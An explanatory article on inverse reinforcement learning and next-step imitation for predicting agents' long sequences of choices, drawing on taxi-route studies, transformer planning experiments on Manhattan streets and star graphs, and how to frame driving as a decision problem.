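# Inverse reinforcement learning for predicting what an agent will do over a long sequence of choices

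## Predicting an agent's choices from a record of past ones

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goal from a record of its past actions. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. An analyst can use the estimated goal to predict the agent's later choices by computing what an agent with that goal would do next, and an engineer can use it to build a machine that pursues the same goal. IRL is one of the two main branches of imitation learning, which is learning behaviour from examples. The other branch learns the actions directly, without estimating the goal.

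An analyst might have records of a driver's past trips across a city and want to predict which roads the driver will take tomorrow. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to solve a very similar problem, predicting the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from GPS traces that covered more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks.

Each recorded trip is a *demonstration*, a sequence of situations and the action the driver took in each. The situation is called the *state*, which here is the road segment the car is on. An *action* is a move onto another segment at an intersection. The Pittsburgh network has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The *task horizon* is the number of steps in the sequence the analyst wants to predict, so a trip with 50 turning decisions has a task horizon of 50. The planning horizon, by contrast, is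 how far ahead the driver thinks when choosing a turn. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might give a driver heading to the airport an 80% chance of turning left at a particular junction and a 20% chance of going straight.

The *reward* is the number the modelled driver gains or loses at each step. For driving, it is easier to talk about a *cost*, which is a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues built theirs from *features*, or measured properties of the road: its type, its speed category, its number of lanes, and whether the driver went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. A path is then a list of 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and its total reward is a weighted sum of those counts. The analyst does not know the weights and has to fit them. The team expressed the fitted weights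 in seconds, which makes them easy to interpret. They also fitted a cost of 1.4 seconds for every segment, which penalizes routes made up of many short streets.

A *Markov decision problem* (MDP) collects these pieces. In the notation of Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards the further off they are. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the car got there. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

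V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In the taxi problem, T is trivial because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. The destination is a state where the car stops and incurs no further penalty. Trips to different destinations are therefore slightly different MDPs, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the same weights apply to all of them.

There are two ways to make the prediction. One is *direct imitation*, or behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict each recorded action from the state in which it was taken. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and minimise the loss. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the survey *Physical AI*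 (2026) gives the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which is small when the model assigns those actions high probability.

IRL starts from the MDP without its reward and looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations near-optimal. Most IRL algorithms guess a reward, solve the MDP under that guess, compare the resulting behaviour with the record, adjust the guess and repeat. To predict a trip, the analyst solves the MDP for that trip with the learned reward.

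Gammelli and colleagues compare behavioural cloning with IRL using the example of a drive across a city. Behavioural cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, and it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. IRL might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which can be used anywhere with speed limits and stop signs. The argument is an old one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who developed the first algorithms for the MDP version of IRL, calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

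### The claim that distant consequences need a planner

Ziebart and colleagues open their paper by arguing that inverse reinforcement learning is worth its added complexity. Purposeful behaviour, they write, is "quite difficult for general-purpose statistical machine learning algorithms" to capture, because the algorithms must often reason about the consequences of actions far into the future.

A driver leaving home can turn left or right. Left leads to two minutes on a slow street and then eight on the interstate. Right leads to one minute on a fast avenue and then fourteen minutes through traffic lights. The driver turns left because the whole route is five minutes shorter, though someone who looked only at the next road would expect a right turn. A model that learns to predict the turn from the current situation has to learn the effect of the later roads from examples, and has to do so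 again for each new junction and destination.

The remedy in the 2008 paper is to restrict the learner to policies that solve some MDP on the known road map. The learner then has to fit only a couple of dozen weights, whereas a table of turning probabilities would have up to 900,000 entries for each destination. The planner computes the rest from those weights. For example, if the weights give interstate miles a small penalty, the planner finds which turns near home lead to the interstate, even on streets that appear in no demonstration. The method assumes that the driver behaves roughly like the solution of such an MDP.

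The reasoning behind the claim is sound within its limits, but the paper's experiments do not test it. They compare the new method with two other IRL models and a planner that always takes the fastest route, but not with a general-purpose learner. The claim is better read as a motivation that later work had to check. *Physical AI* takes a contrary view, attributing the failures of imitation to thin data coverage, too little history in the input, training choices and shifts between training and use, and explicitly not to supervised learning itself.

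### Predicting the driver and replacing the driver

People use a record of trips either to predict what the driver will do, for example to warn them of a jam on the road they are about to take, or to act in the driver's place, as a self-driving car does. Arora and Doshi sort the applications of IRL into these two groups. The taxi work falls under prediction, as does forecasting how pedestrians will move. In their best-known example of acting, researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres under the learned reward.

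A model can be good at acting in an agent's place but bad at predicting what the agent will do. If a driver alternates between two equally good routes to the office, a car that always takes the first route is a good replacement for the driver, but a forecast that always names the first route is wrong half the time. The reverse can happen when the agent makes mistakes. If the driver misses the same exit once a week, a model used for forecasting should include the missed exit, but a model that drives the car should not.

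The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) returns a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This guarantee about performance gives little assurance that the learner will make the same choices as the expert. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, writes that the ability to imitate a person's imperfect but deliberate behaviour implies the ability to predict it. This follows if imitation means reproducing the full distribution of behaviour, including mistakes, but not if it means only performing as well as the person.

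### Where the idea came from

Work on the inverse problem began before machine learning researchers took it up. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the problem's constraints, looked for the criterion that would lead to that policy, and solved some simple cases. According to Bagnell, Rudolf Kalman asked a year later whether a given linear controller is optimal under some cost function, and answered the question for systems with one input and one output.

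Economists developed a similar approach from a different starting point. Rust (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, observed that the statistics of random processes and the theory of optimal control had both matured with little contact between them, and that work had only recently begun on inference for processes that arise as solutions to optimisation problems. His famous case is Harold Zurcher, who ran the bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin. As the online chapter *Rust 1987* explains, Zurcher had to decide each period whether to replace a bus's engine. Replacement is expensive, but the cost of breakdowns rises with mileage, so the decision to keep an old engine today depends on what it will cost later. Rust modelled Zurcher as solving an MDP. Economists call this approach structural estimation because it estimates the parameters of an assumed decision problem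 instead of fitting a curve to the decisions.

In computer science, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for MDPs and characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is very large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. The paper also named two uses, acquiring a skill and finding out what a natural system optimises, which are similar to the two purposes above.

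Much of the later work tried to handle the ambiguity. Abbeel and Ng took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and looked for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's, which makes it unnecessary to find the true weights. Nathan Ratliff, J. Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), looked for a reward under which the demonstrated path scores better than the alternatives by a margin. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this fails when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else, which happens often with imperfect drivers. They instead assigned a probability to every path. The computer scientists' methods then converged with the economists'. Bagnell notes that a 2010 version of Ziebart's method can also be read as optimal control disturbed by shocks the observer cannot see, and he credits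 the idea to Rust's 1994 handbook chapter, *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*.

Inconsistent terminology makes this literature harder to search. Bagnell prefers "inverse optimal control" because reinforcement learning usually means learning in an unknown system, whereas here only the reward is unknown. Arora and Doshi instead use "inverse optimal control" to mean recovering a function that maps states to actions. Most other researchers use "IRL".

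### How to score a prediction

There are several ways to score a model's predictions on trips it was not trained on, and they can give conflicting results.

The finest-grained score is the log probability of the next action. At each step of a withheld trip, the model receives the car's true position and gives a probability for each available turn. The score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the turn the driver took, averaged over steps. Confident errors lower the score sharply, and giving zero probability to a turn the driver took makes it negative infinity. Direct imitation optimises this same quantity, up to a sign, in training, so the score favours that method.

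When each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road network, the log probability of a whole path is the sum of those step scores. Ziebart and colleagues report an average of −6.85 for their model. If the logarithm is natural, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 940 for the exact route the driver took, which is low partly because a city offers so many routes. This figure is for the training set according to the paper's running text, but for the withheld paths according to the table's caption. The caption is probably right, since the other scores come from withheld trips. Comparisons on this score are fair only if both models spread their probability over the same set of possible paths. Some models, such as maximum margin planning, cannot be compared this way because they pick a best path without giving probabilities.

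Such models can be scored by the share of distance matched, which is how much of the real route the model's most likely path covers. The 2008 model matched 78.79%, compared with 72.38% for the fastest-route planner, which learned nothing from the drivers. Sensible routes between the same endpoints tend to share the roads near each end, so even a simple planner scores high, and without that baseline 78.79% would look far more impressive than it is.

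A stricter version counts the trips on which the prediction matches at least 90% of the distance. The 2008 model met this threshold on 52.98% of trips and the fastest-route planner on 43.12%. Exact match raises the threshold to 100%. It is easy to understand but harsh, because a prediction that is off by one parallel street fails just like one that heads for the wrong side of the river.

None of this shows what happens when the model drives. To find out, the analyst needs a *rollout*, which is a sequence produced by letting the policy run on its own output, and a measure of the result, such as arrival time, crashes or total reward. Arora and Doshi explain that agreement on actions is a poor substitute because two policies that differ in only one state can have very different outcomes if the right action in that state is crucial. They recommend comparing the value of the learned policy with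 the value of the expert's, both computed under the true reward. This works in a simulation where the experimenter wrote the reward, but not with real taxi drivers, whose true reward is unknown.

Bagnell describes a simple model that learned to steer in a driving video game from screenshots. Its error on held-out examples was close to its training error, which is normally a good sign, but when it drove, it failed about three or four times per lap. Small errors carried the car into situations missing from the training data, a problem that matters mainly when a model has to act.

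### What 95% accuracy per step is worth

Even for pure prediction, a good score on single steps can hide a poor one on whole trips. Let a model name the right next turn 95% of the time, and let its errors be independent from step to step. The chance that it gets every one of 50 turns right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

If a model predicts each step with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it predicts an exact 50-step path 7.7% of the time. The figure is about 60% for 10 steps and about 1 in 28,500 for 200 steps. Predicting all 50 steps correctly half the time requires 98.6% accuracy per step, and doing so 90% of the time requires 99.8%. A seemingly small improvement in accuracy per step, from 95% to 99%, raises the chance of predicting the whole 50-step path from 7.7% to 60.5%.

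This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which doesn't hold for real trips. If the model's errors all fall on the same few trips, perhaps because the driver was running an unusual errand, 95% accuracy per step could mean that 95% of trips are predicted perfectly and the other 5% are wrong throughout. If every trip instead contains two or three errors, the step accuracy is still about 95%, but no trip is predicted perfectly. The same step accuracy is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 95% of trips being predicted perfectly.

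Many steps involve no real decision, which makes the problem worse. If 40 of the 50 steps are obvious and the model always gets them right, an average accuracy of 95% means it gets only 75% of the ten real decisions right, and its chance of predicting the whole trip correctly drops to 5.6%. Analysts who care about whole routes therefore have to measure how often the model predicts the
entire route correctly.

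### What to hold back

The other half of any test is the choice of which trips to withhold, and it decides what a good score means.

Models are usually tested on new trips from the same source as the training data. Ziebart and colleagues cut their traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403. They gave each model the origin and the destination, so the test covered only the choice of route. This kind of test shows whether a model captures habits in familiar places. It may show very little for somebody who drives to the same office every day, because the withheld trips are copies of the training trips and a model that memorised those would score very well. To test predictions of future trips, the analyst should at least withhold the latest weeks instead of a random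 sample.

Withholding destinations is a harder test. The analyst removes every trip that ends in, say, the northern suburbs, trains the model on the rest, and has it predict routes to the northern suburbs. Memorised turns are then of limited use. This directly tests IRL's assumption that one set of weights serves all destinations, which could well be false, since a driver may accept tolls only on the way to the airport. The analyst can also withhold drivers. The Pittsburgh model has a single collective reward for 25 taxi drivers, and only a test on another driver would show whether it applies beyond that group.

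The most demanding test changes the road network, by closing a bridge or moving to another city. The case for IRL ought to be strongest here. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact, so the analyst can edit the map and solve again. Ziebart and colleagues say their model generalises to road networks it has not encountered, but their experiment used only Pittsburgh. Unlike the other tests, this one also depends on what the driver knows. A model that replans around a closed bridge predicts a detour from the first turn, but a driver who hasn't heard about the closure will go straight to the bridge. The prediction will then be wrong even if every weight in the reward is right.

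## Why plans are hard to learn one action at a time

A basic fact about probability seems to refute the claim that distant consequences need a planner. The probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its turns, each taken given the destination g and the turns before it:

P(a₁, a₂, …, a_T | g) = P(a₁ | g) · P(a₂ | g, a₁) · … · P(a_T | g, a₁, …, a_{T−1})

If a driver turns left at the first junction on 80% of trips and then takes the interstate on 90% of those, the driver does both on 72% of trips. Multiplying the probability of each turn, given the turns before it, gives the probability of the whole route, even for a driver who plans fifty turns ahead. A model that gives the right probability to every next turn therefore gives the right probability to every route. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes this as the most tempting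 defence of next-token prediction, the standard way of training language models. A *token* is one item in a sequence, such as a word or a turn. Next-token prediction on driving records is direct imitation with the whole trip so far as input.

IRL models also produce next-turn probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give each route a weight that grows with its reward. The probability of a turn is the total weight of the routes that begin with it, divided by the total for all the available turns. An analyst could copy these probabilities into a table and make the same forecasts without the planner. Because the two approaches can express the same behaviour, any advantage of the planner has to come from learning that behaviour from limited data.

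The argument from probability also requires exactly correct predictions, and nearly correct ones can be much worse. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next moves in every situation also allows exactly the legal sequences. They then show that a nearly perfect score guarantees little, using a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks columns at random names a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though its choices don't depend on the board.

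### A bridge closed ten kilometres ahead

A driver leaves home for a hospital across the river. The left-hand route crosses the old bridge, ten kilometres away, and takes 20 minutes. The right-hand route uses the motorway crossing and takes 26 minutes. One morning the old bridge closes, so anyone who turns left has to double back and takes 45 minutes. The best first turn is now right, although the roads, speed limits and traffic at the first junction are the same as the day before.

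A learner given only the features of that junction gets the same input on both days, so it has to give the same forecast. If the bridge closes one day in ten and the driver always knows, the most accurate forecast is a 90% chance of turning left, every day. More data will not improve that forecast. Adding the driver's past turns to the input helps only later in the trip. Once the driver has turned right, a model could infer that something is wrong with the bridge, but the turn the analyst wanted to predict has already happened.

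Bagnell makes a similar argument about Crusher, an off-road robot whose human-provided waypoints were typically between half a kilometre and ten kilometres apart. He thinks a controller that reacted only to what the robot could currently sense would be unlikely to make meaningful progress. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, and he cites no experiment for it.

Giving the learner everything, including the destination and the state of every bridge, provides enough information, but the learner still has to find out how each closure affects each turn on the way to each destination. A city with 20 bridges and 100 destinations has 2,100 combinations even if no two bridges ever close at once. Ziebart and colleagues trained on roughly 1,850 trips, which would be less than one per combination, and each trip passes through only a tiny share of the city's junctions.

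They made this objection to Liao and colleagues' 2007 route model, which learned the probabilities of local actions from GPS traces. They conceded that the model could represent the same distributions as their own. But a road closure can change action probabilities throughout the network, so the model would have to learn a separate set for every destination and context, each from very sparse data. With a planner, the analyst can instead delete the closed road from the map and solve again.

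The objection is decisive against a model that stores a separate set of probabilities for each context, but weaker against a neural network. A network uses the same parameters in every situation, so it might learn the general effect of closures from the ones in its training data. Only experiments can show whether networks do this.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a city's layout from routes alone. Their taxi records gave only the start and end of each ride in Manhattan, so they generated the routes between those points by computer. One set contains 2.9 million shortest paths. Another contains 31 million shortest paths computed after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks through the streets. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

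For each set, the team trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, to predict the next direction of travel from the origin, the destination and the directions so far. No pair of origin and destination appeared in both the training and the test data.

On undisturbed routes, the models' top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. When they generated whole routes for new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% were valid, meaning every turn existed and the route ended at the destination. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that next-step training can produce a plan, since the first turn of a shortest path depends on every street after it.

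The team then looked for gaps in what the models had learned about the map. Two trips that have reached the same intersection and are heading for the same destination should have the same legal continuations. On a test of this consistency, where a perfect model scores 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10, the noisy-path model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50. The street map the team reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

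The last test introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, it replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that left a way to reach the destination in under 100 moves. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
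| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path model seems to have recovered from almost no detours, even when each turn had only a 1% chance of one. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so at that rate about 68% of rides would have no detour, and the model completed 69%. When each detour took the turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, instead of a random one, the random-walk model's score at a 75% chance of a detour per turn fell further, to 51%.

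The differences between the rows come largely from the training data. A driver who always takes the shortest path never makes a wrong turn, so the records contain no examples of recovering from one, whereas random walks pass through all sorts of awkward positions. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games coped with forced moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. This supports the view in *Physical AI* that thin coverage causes many failures of imitation. But it isn't practical to collect 91 million random trips from real drivers, and records of purposeful driving look much more like the training data for the top two rows.

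These experiments provide little evidence of how well either approach predicts people, because no human chose the routes and a valid route might not be the one a driver would take. A planner with the correct map would score 100% in every column, but only because its designers gave it the map, which the transformers had to infer.

### Attempts to repair the taxi models

Too little training probably explains part of the random-walk model's poor performance. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the same routes for six passes instead of one because performance had not levelled off after the first. With random detours on 75% of turns, their ordinary next-token model produced valid routes 85% of the time, compared with 74% in the original study.

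They raised this to 95% with *multi-token prediction*, which trains a model to predict the next several tokens at once, in this case eight. Their own method also reached 95%. It trains the network to predict its next internal state from the current state and the next turn, which pushes the state to become a compact summary of the trip so far. It scored 0.71 on the consistency test, better than the ordinary model's 0.65 but still far from perfect.

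Performance on the shortest-path data was much harder to improve. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained for 30 passes and tested with detours on 1% of turns. Their next-token model completed 69.2% of routes, almost the same as the original figure, so longer training had not helped. Predicting eight tokens ahead raised this to 71.6%. Tying those predictions to the network's later internal states raised it to 73.3%, closing about four points of a 31-point gap.

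Zhong and colleagues also found a drawback to multi-token prediction. Suppose one training route runs from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a small model of this case to predict the place two steps ahead strengthened the move from A to D, which appears in neither route. On a larger synthetic street network, training on four tokens at once reduced the probability the model gave to legal moves from 99.8% to 98.9%. Their correction raised it to 99.4%.

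In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the original diagnosis. They examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.4% of intersections, the model's internal representation identified exactly the legal moves. To test whether the model also encoded the connections between intersections, they inserted the representation of one intersection, fed in a move, and checked which other intersection's representation became most active. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

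On their account, the model fails when its signal for the current position weakens. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so the pattern for another intersection can then take over and lead to a turn that doesn't exist at the true one. This happens most on long rides that are still far from their destination. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the goal made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary use, but 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations. Forced detours cause the same problem by repeatedly moving the ride away from its goal. When each step had a 75% chance of forcing the least likely legal turn, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides.

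The researchers checked this by intervening on the network. In one common type of failure, a wrong intersection had become the most active. Strengthening the signal for the true one removed 56% of the probability on illegal moves, and clearing the interference removed 80%. These interventions are good evidence about the cause, but they require knowing the true position, so they can't be used directly as a fix. They also explain the failures of the random-walk model, which are mild compared with the collapse of the two models trained on purposeful routes.

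Another option is to catch mistakes after they happen. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to output a stop signal after an impossible move. An outside program then discards the attempt and starts again. This made planning more reliable on graphs, mazes and an arithmetic puzzle. The stop signal would not help with the closed bridge if the model still treated the crossing as open, and it can't predict which of two legal turns the driver will prefer.

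### A planning task that next-step training fails

The taxi models learned to plan but failed when disturbed. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which a model trained to predict the next token fails to learn the plan, even when the test problems come from the same source as the training problems.

Each problem is a small star-shaped map, with several arms that lead out from a central start and never branch. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The places get new random labels in every problem, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The only real decision is which arm to enter, and a simple way to choose is to trace the connections back from the goal to the start.

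The trouble comes from *teacher forcing*, the usual way to train a next-token predictor. When the model predicts the fourth place on the path, it sees the correct first three, so it can find the fourth by looking up the one connection that leads onward from the third, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every place except the first one after the start.

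Once the model has learned the shortcut, only predicting that first place still trains it to plan. To predict it correctly, the model has to trace the whole arm backwards, and a single wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. A partly correct method therefore barely improves the predictions. If there are ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove under stated assumptions that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

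The experiments match this account. After training on up to 200,000 problems, models fitted their training data perfectly but solved new problems about as often as they would by picking an arm at random, which is about 20% of the time with five arms. This was true of small transformers, the larger pretrained transformer GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. When given the first place on a random arm, a model nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

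Two changes to the training confirmed the cause. Training models to give the path in reverse made the task easy, since each step back from the goal is a simple look-up. Hiding the correct path during training removed the shortcut. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier maps, models learned the task and solved new problems.

The model gets the first step wrong, so this failure differs from small errors building up over a long sequence. It resembles the bridge example, where one early turn depends on something far away and many later turns follow easily from the road the driver is already on.

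### What later work changed

Other researchers have reproduced the failure, but under considerably narrower conditions. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, described it as an open question whether standard language models trained with teacher forcing could learn the task at all. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that they can learn it with perfect accuracy if they also learn to predict the description of the map as well as the path. They need a great deal of data, however, and on some maps even a large amount was occasionally not enough.

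How well next-token training learns to plan also depends on the shape of the map. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), it stayed at 50% on a star with two arms. It began to learn when the star was replaced with a binary tree, where the previous place on the path no longer revealed the next one, although multi-token prediction still did better. Road networks are closer to the tree in this respect, because most junctions offer more than one way on. The star is an unusually bad case for direct imitation, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to how well direct imitation would predict routes.

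Several other training methods solve the star itself. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) describes a model that learns the order in which later tokens will appear. It solved a five-armed star perfectly, while multi-token prediction with four extra outputs failed. Teoh and colleagues report close to 100% on stars with up to seven arms. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. They also came close to perfect accuracy, while the left-to-right baseline again did no better than guessing. So a learner can acquire this kind of foresight without an estimated reward, but the training method matters a lot.

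Whether the map stays the same also matters. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) distinguishes problems that present a new map each time from problems that all use one map, which the network can store in its weights. The original failure concerns new maps. Manhattan is a single map, which may help explain why the shortest-path taxi model could choose good first turns. A closed bridge is an in-between case, because the model can store most of the city but has to combine it with a closure it learns about only from the input.

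### How the failure looks in practice

The usual symptom is that a model predicts next steps well but whole routes poorly. Suppose the route follows one arm of a two-armed star and has nine places to predict. A model that guesses the first step, then continues along the arm the agent actually took, gets about 94% of next steps right but the whole path only half the time.

Rare events make the problem even harder to notice. Suppose the driver makes 50 turns on the way to the hospital, the bridge closes on one day in 50, and a model that ignores closures predicts every turn correctly except the first one on those days. The scorer then gives the model the driver's actual turn, a right, and the remaining turns are easy to predict. The model's next-turn accuracy is 99.96%, but a route forecast made before departure is wrong every day the bridge is closed.

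Checking whether turns are legal can miss failures to pursue a new goal. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model has an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed this signal, the model kept making legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

After a detour, an analyst who knows where the driver is can try starting a new forecast from the current intersection. The shortest-path model produced valid routes for 99% of new origin-destination pairs, so it would probably produce valid routes for most of these too. Restarting does not help with the closed bridge, because the origin and destination are the same as on any other morning.

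## Describing the agent's situation as a decision problem

A planner can handle the closed bridge only if the analyst describes the driver's whole situation as an MDP, and any part of that description can be wrong.

The learner chooses only the reward, which for driving is a cost in seconds for each move from one road segment to the next. The planner then works backwards from the destination. Let C(s) be the lowest total cost of reaching the destination from segment s, c(s, a) the cost of turn a, and s′ the segment it leads to. Then

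C(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + C(s′) ], with C(destination) = 0

The modelled driver takes the turn with the lowest total time, or usually takes it if the model allows for mistakes. Suppose no recorded trip ever used Elm Street. Turning left off it takes 40 seconds and leaves 300 seconds of driving, while turning right takes 20 seconds and leaves 350. The planner predicts a left turn because the total is 340 seconds rather than 370, whereas a table of observed turning frequencies would have no data for Elm Street.

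Restricting the learner to solutions of this kind rules out some behaviour. If the best route from home to the hospital crosses the north bridge and passes the market, no route to the market can be better than its first part, because a better one would improve the hospital trip too. The model therefore can't represent a driver who uses the north bridge for the hospital trip but prefers the south bridge when going only as far as the market. This means the analyst can learn from one hospital trip about trips to every place along the way. The analyst can also check the records for drivers who break this pattern before fitting the model.

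### Counting what has to be learned

A reward table needs fewer entries than a policy table. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, point out that a reward table grows as S × A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions in each. A policy table grows as S² × A, because the best turn depends on the destination and any state can be the destination. In the Pittsburgh example, the 900,000 actions are all the turns in the network, so 900,000 is already S × A.

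| What the learner has to fit | Numbers for Pittsburgh |
|---|---|
| A probability for every turn and destination | 270,000,000,000 |
| A cost for every turn | 900,000 |
| A weight for each feature count | 22 |

Sharing one set of costs across all destinations reduces the number of parameters by a factor of 300,000. Building those costs from features reduces it by another factor of about 41,000. Only the sharing depends on a planner, since direct imitation can use road features too. A neural network policy also needs far fewer parameters than the full table. Comparing 270 billion with 22 therefore exaggerates IRL's advantage over a modern alternative.

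The features are still necessary. If each of the roughly 1,850 training trips contained 100 turns, the data would include 185,000 turns, which is less than one for every million entries in the policy table. Even the cost table would have only about one turn for every five entries, so most streets would have no data of their own.

Without a limit on the features, almost any behavior can be the solution to an MDP. For example, any habit that gets a driver to one particular destination is optimal under a reward that gives no penalty for the habitual turn at each junction and a one-second penalty for every other turn. Abbeel and Ng note that their method can learn any reward if each state-action pair has its own feature. But a reward built this way takes as many numbers to specify as the habit itself, and it doesn't help predict what the driver will do on streets they have never used.

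Abbeel and Ng tested a compact reward on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, put rewards in a few of them, and gave the learner one feature per region. With a few demonstrations, IRL came close to the expert's performance. A method that copied the expert's action in cells the expert had visited, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Two other methods stored how often the expert took each action in each region, and they never reached the expert's level. The best move varies within a region, so one set of action frequencies per region can't express it, but a planner can derive the best move for all 16,384 cells from 64 rewards.

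The experiment's setup favoured IRL because the researchers built the true reward from the same 64 regions, and the planner didn't have to learn how moves worked from the demonstrations. The experiment shows how much the restriction can help when its assumptions are true.

### States and actions

A state should contain everything about the present that affects which moves the driver can make and how each is penalized. Ziebart's team and Barnes's team therefore both use road segments as states instead of intersections. Whether a move is a left turn depends on the road the car came from, so a model whose states are intersections cannot penalize left turns.

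Adding detail quickly increases the computation required. Separate states for each hour of the day would turn Pittsburgh's 300,000 states into 7.2 million, and ten fuel levels would make that 72 million. Arora and Doshi explain that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that solving the MDP takes most of the time in each round of IRL. Roboticists often get around this by planning in layers. According to Bagnell, real systems almost always combine a coarse description for long distances with finer descriptions for shorter time scales.

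If the states are too coarse, drivers in the same state with the same destination will make different choices for reasons the model can't represent. The analyst can check for this by sorting the prediction errors by a variable left out of the state. If most of them fall between eight and nine in the morning, the state probably needs to include the time of day.

States are too fine-grained if the analyst can merge them without losing accuracy. Barnes and colleagues merged every road segment that had only one exit into the next segment, since drivers have no decision to make there. They added up the features of the merged segments, which preserves the total reward if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Merging reduced one test network from 124,402 segments to 84,069 and more than doubled the training speed, while the share of exactly predicted routes stayed at about 45%.

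The way actions are defined determines how many decisions the agent makes. Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator ran at ten steps per second, so two minutes of driving gave 1,200 steps, many times the number of turns in a typical city trip. Three of the five actions steered the car smoothly into one of the lanes, and the other two took it off the road on the left or right. The car's speed stayed at 56 miles per hour, so no reward could have made the simulated driver brake.

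Limiting the routes can have the same effect. Barnes and colleagues considered having their model rank only the five or so routes that a map service suggests, but rejected the idea because the driver's actual route is often missing from the list. If many recorded moves don't match any action in the model, or the analyst has to discard many trips, the model probably includes too few actions or routes.

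### Transitions, features and the goal

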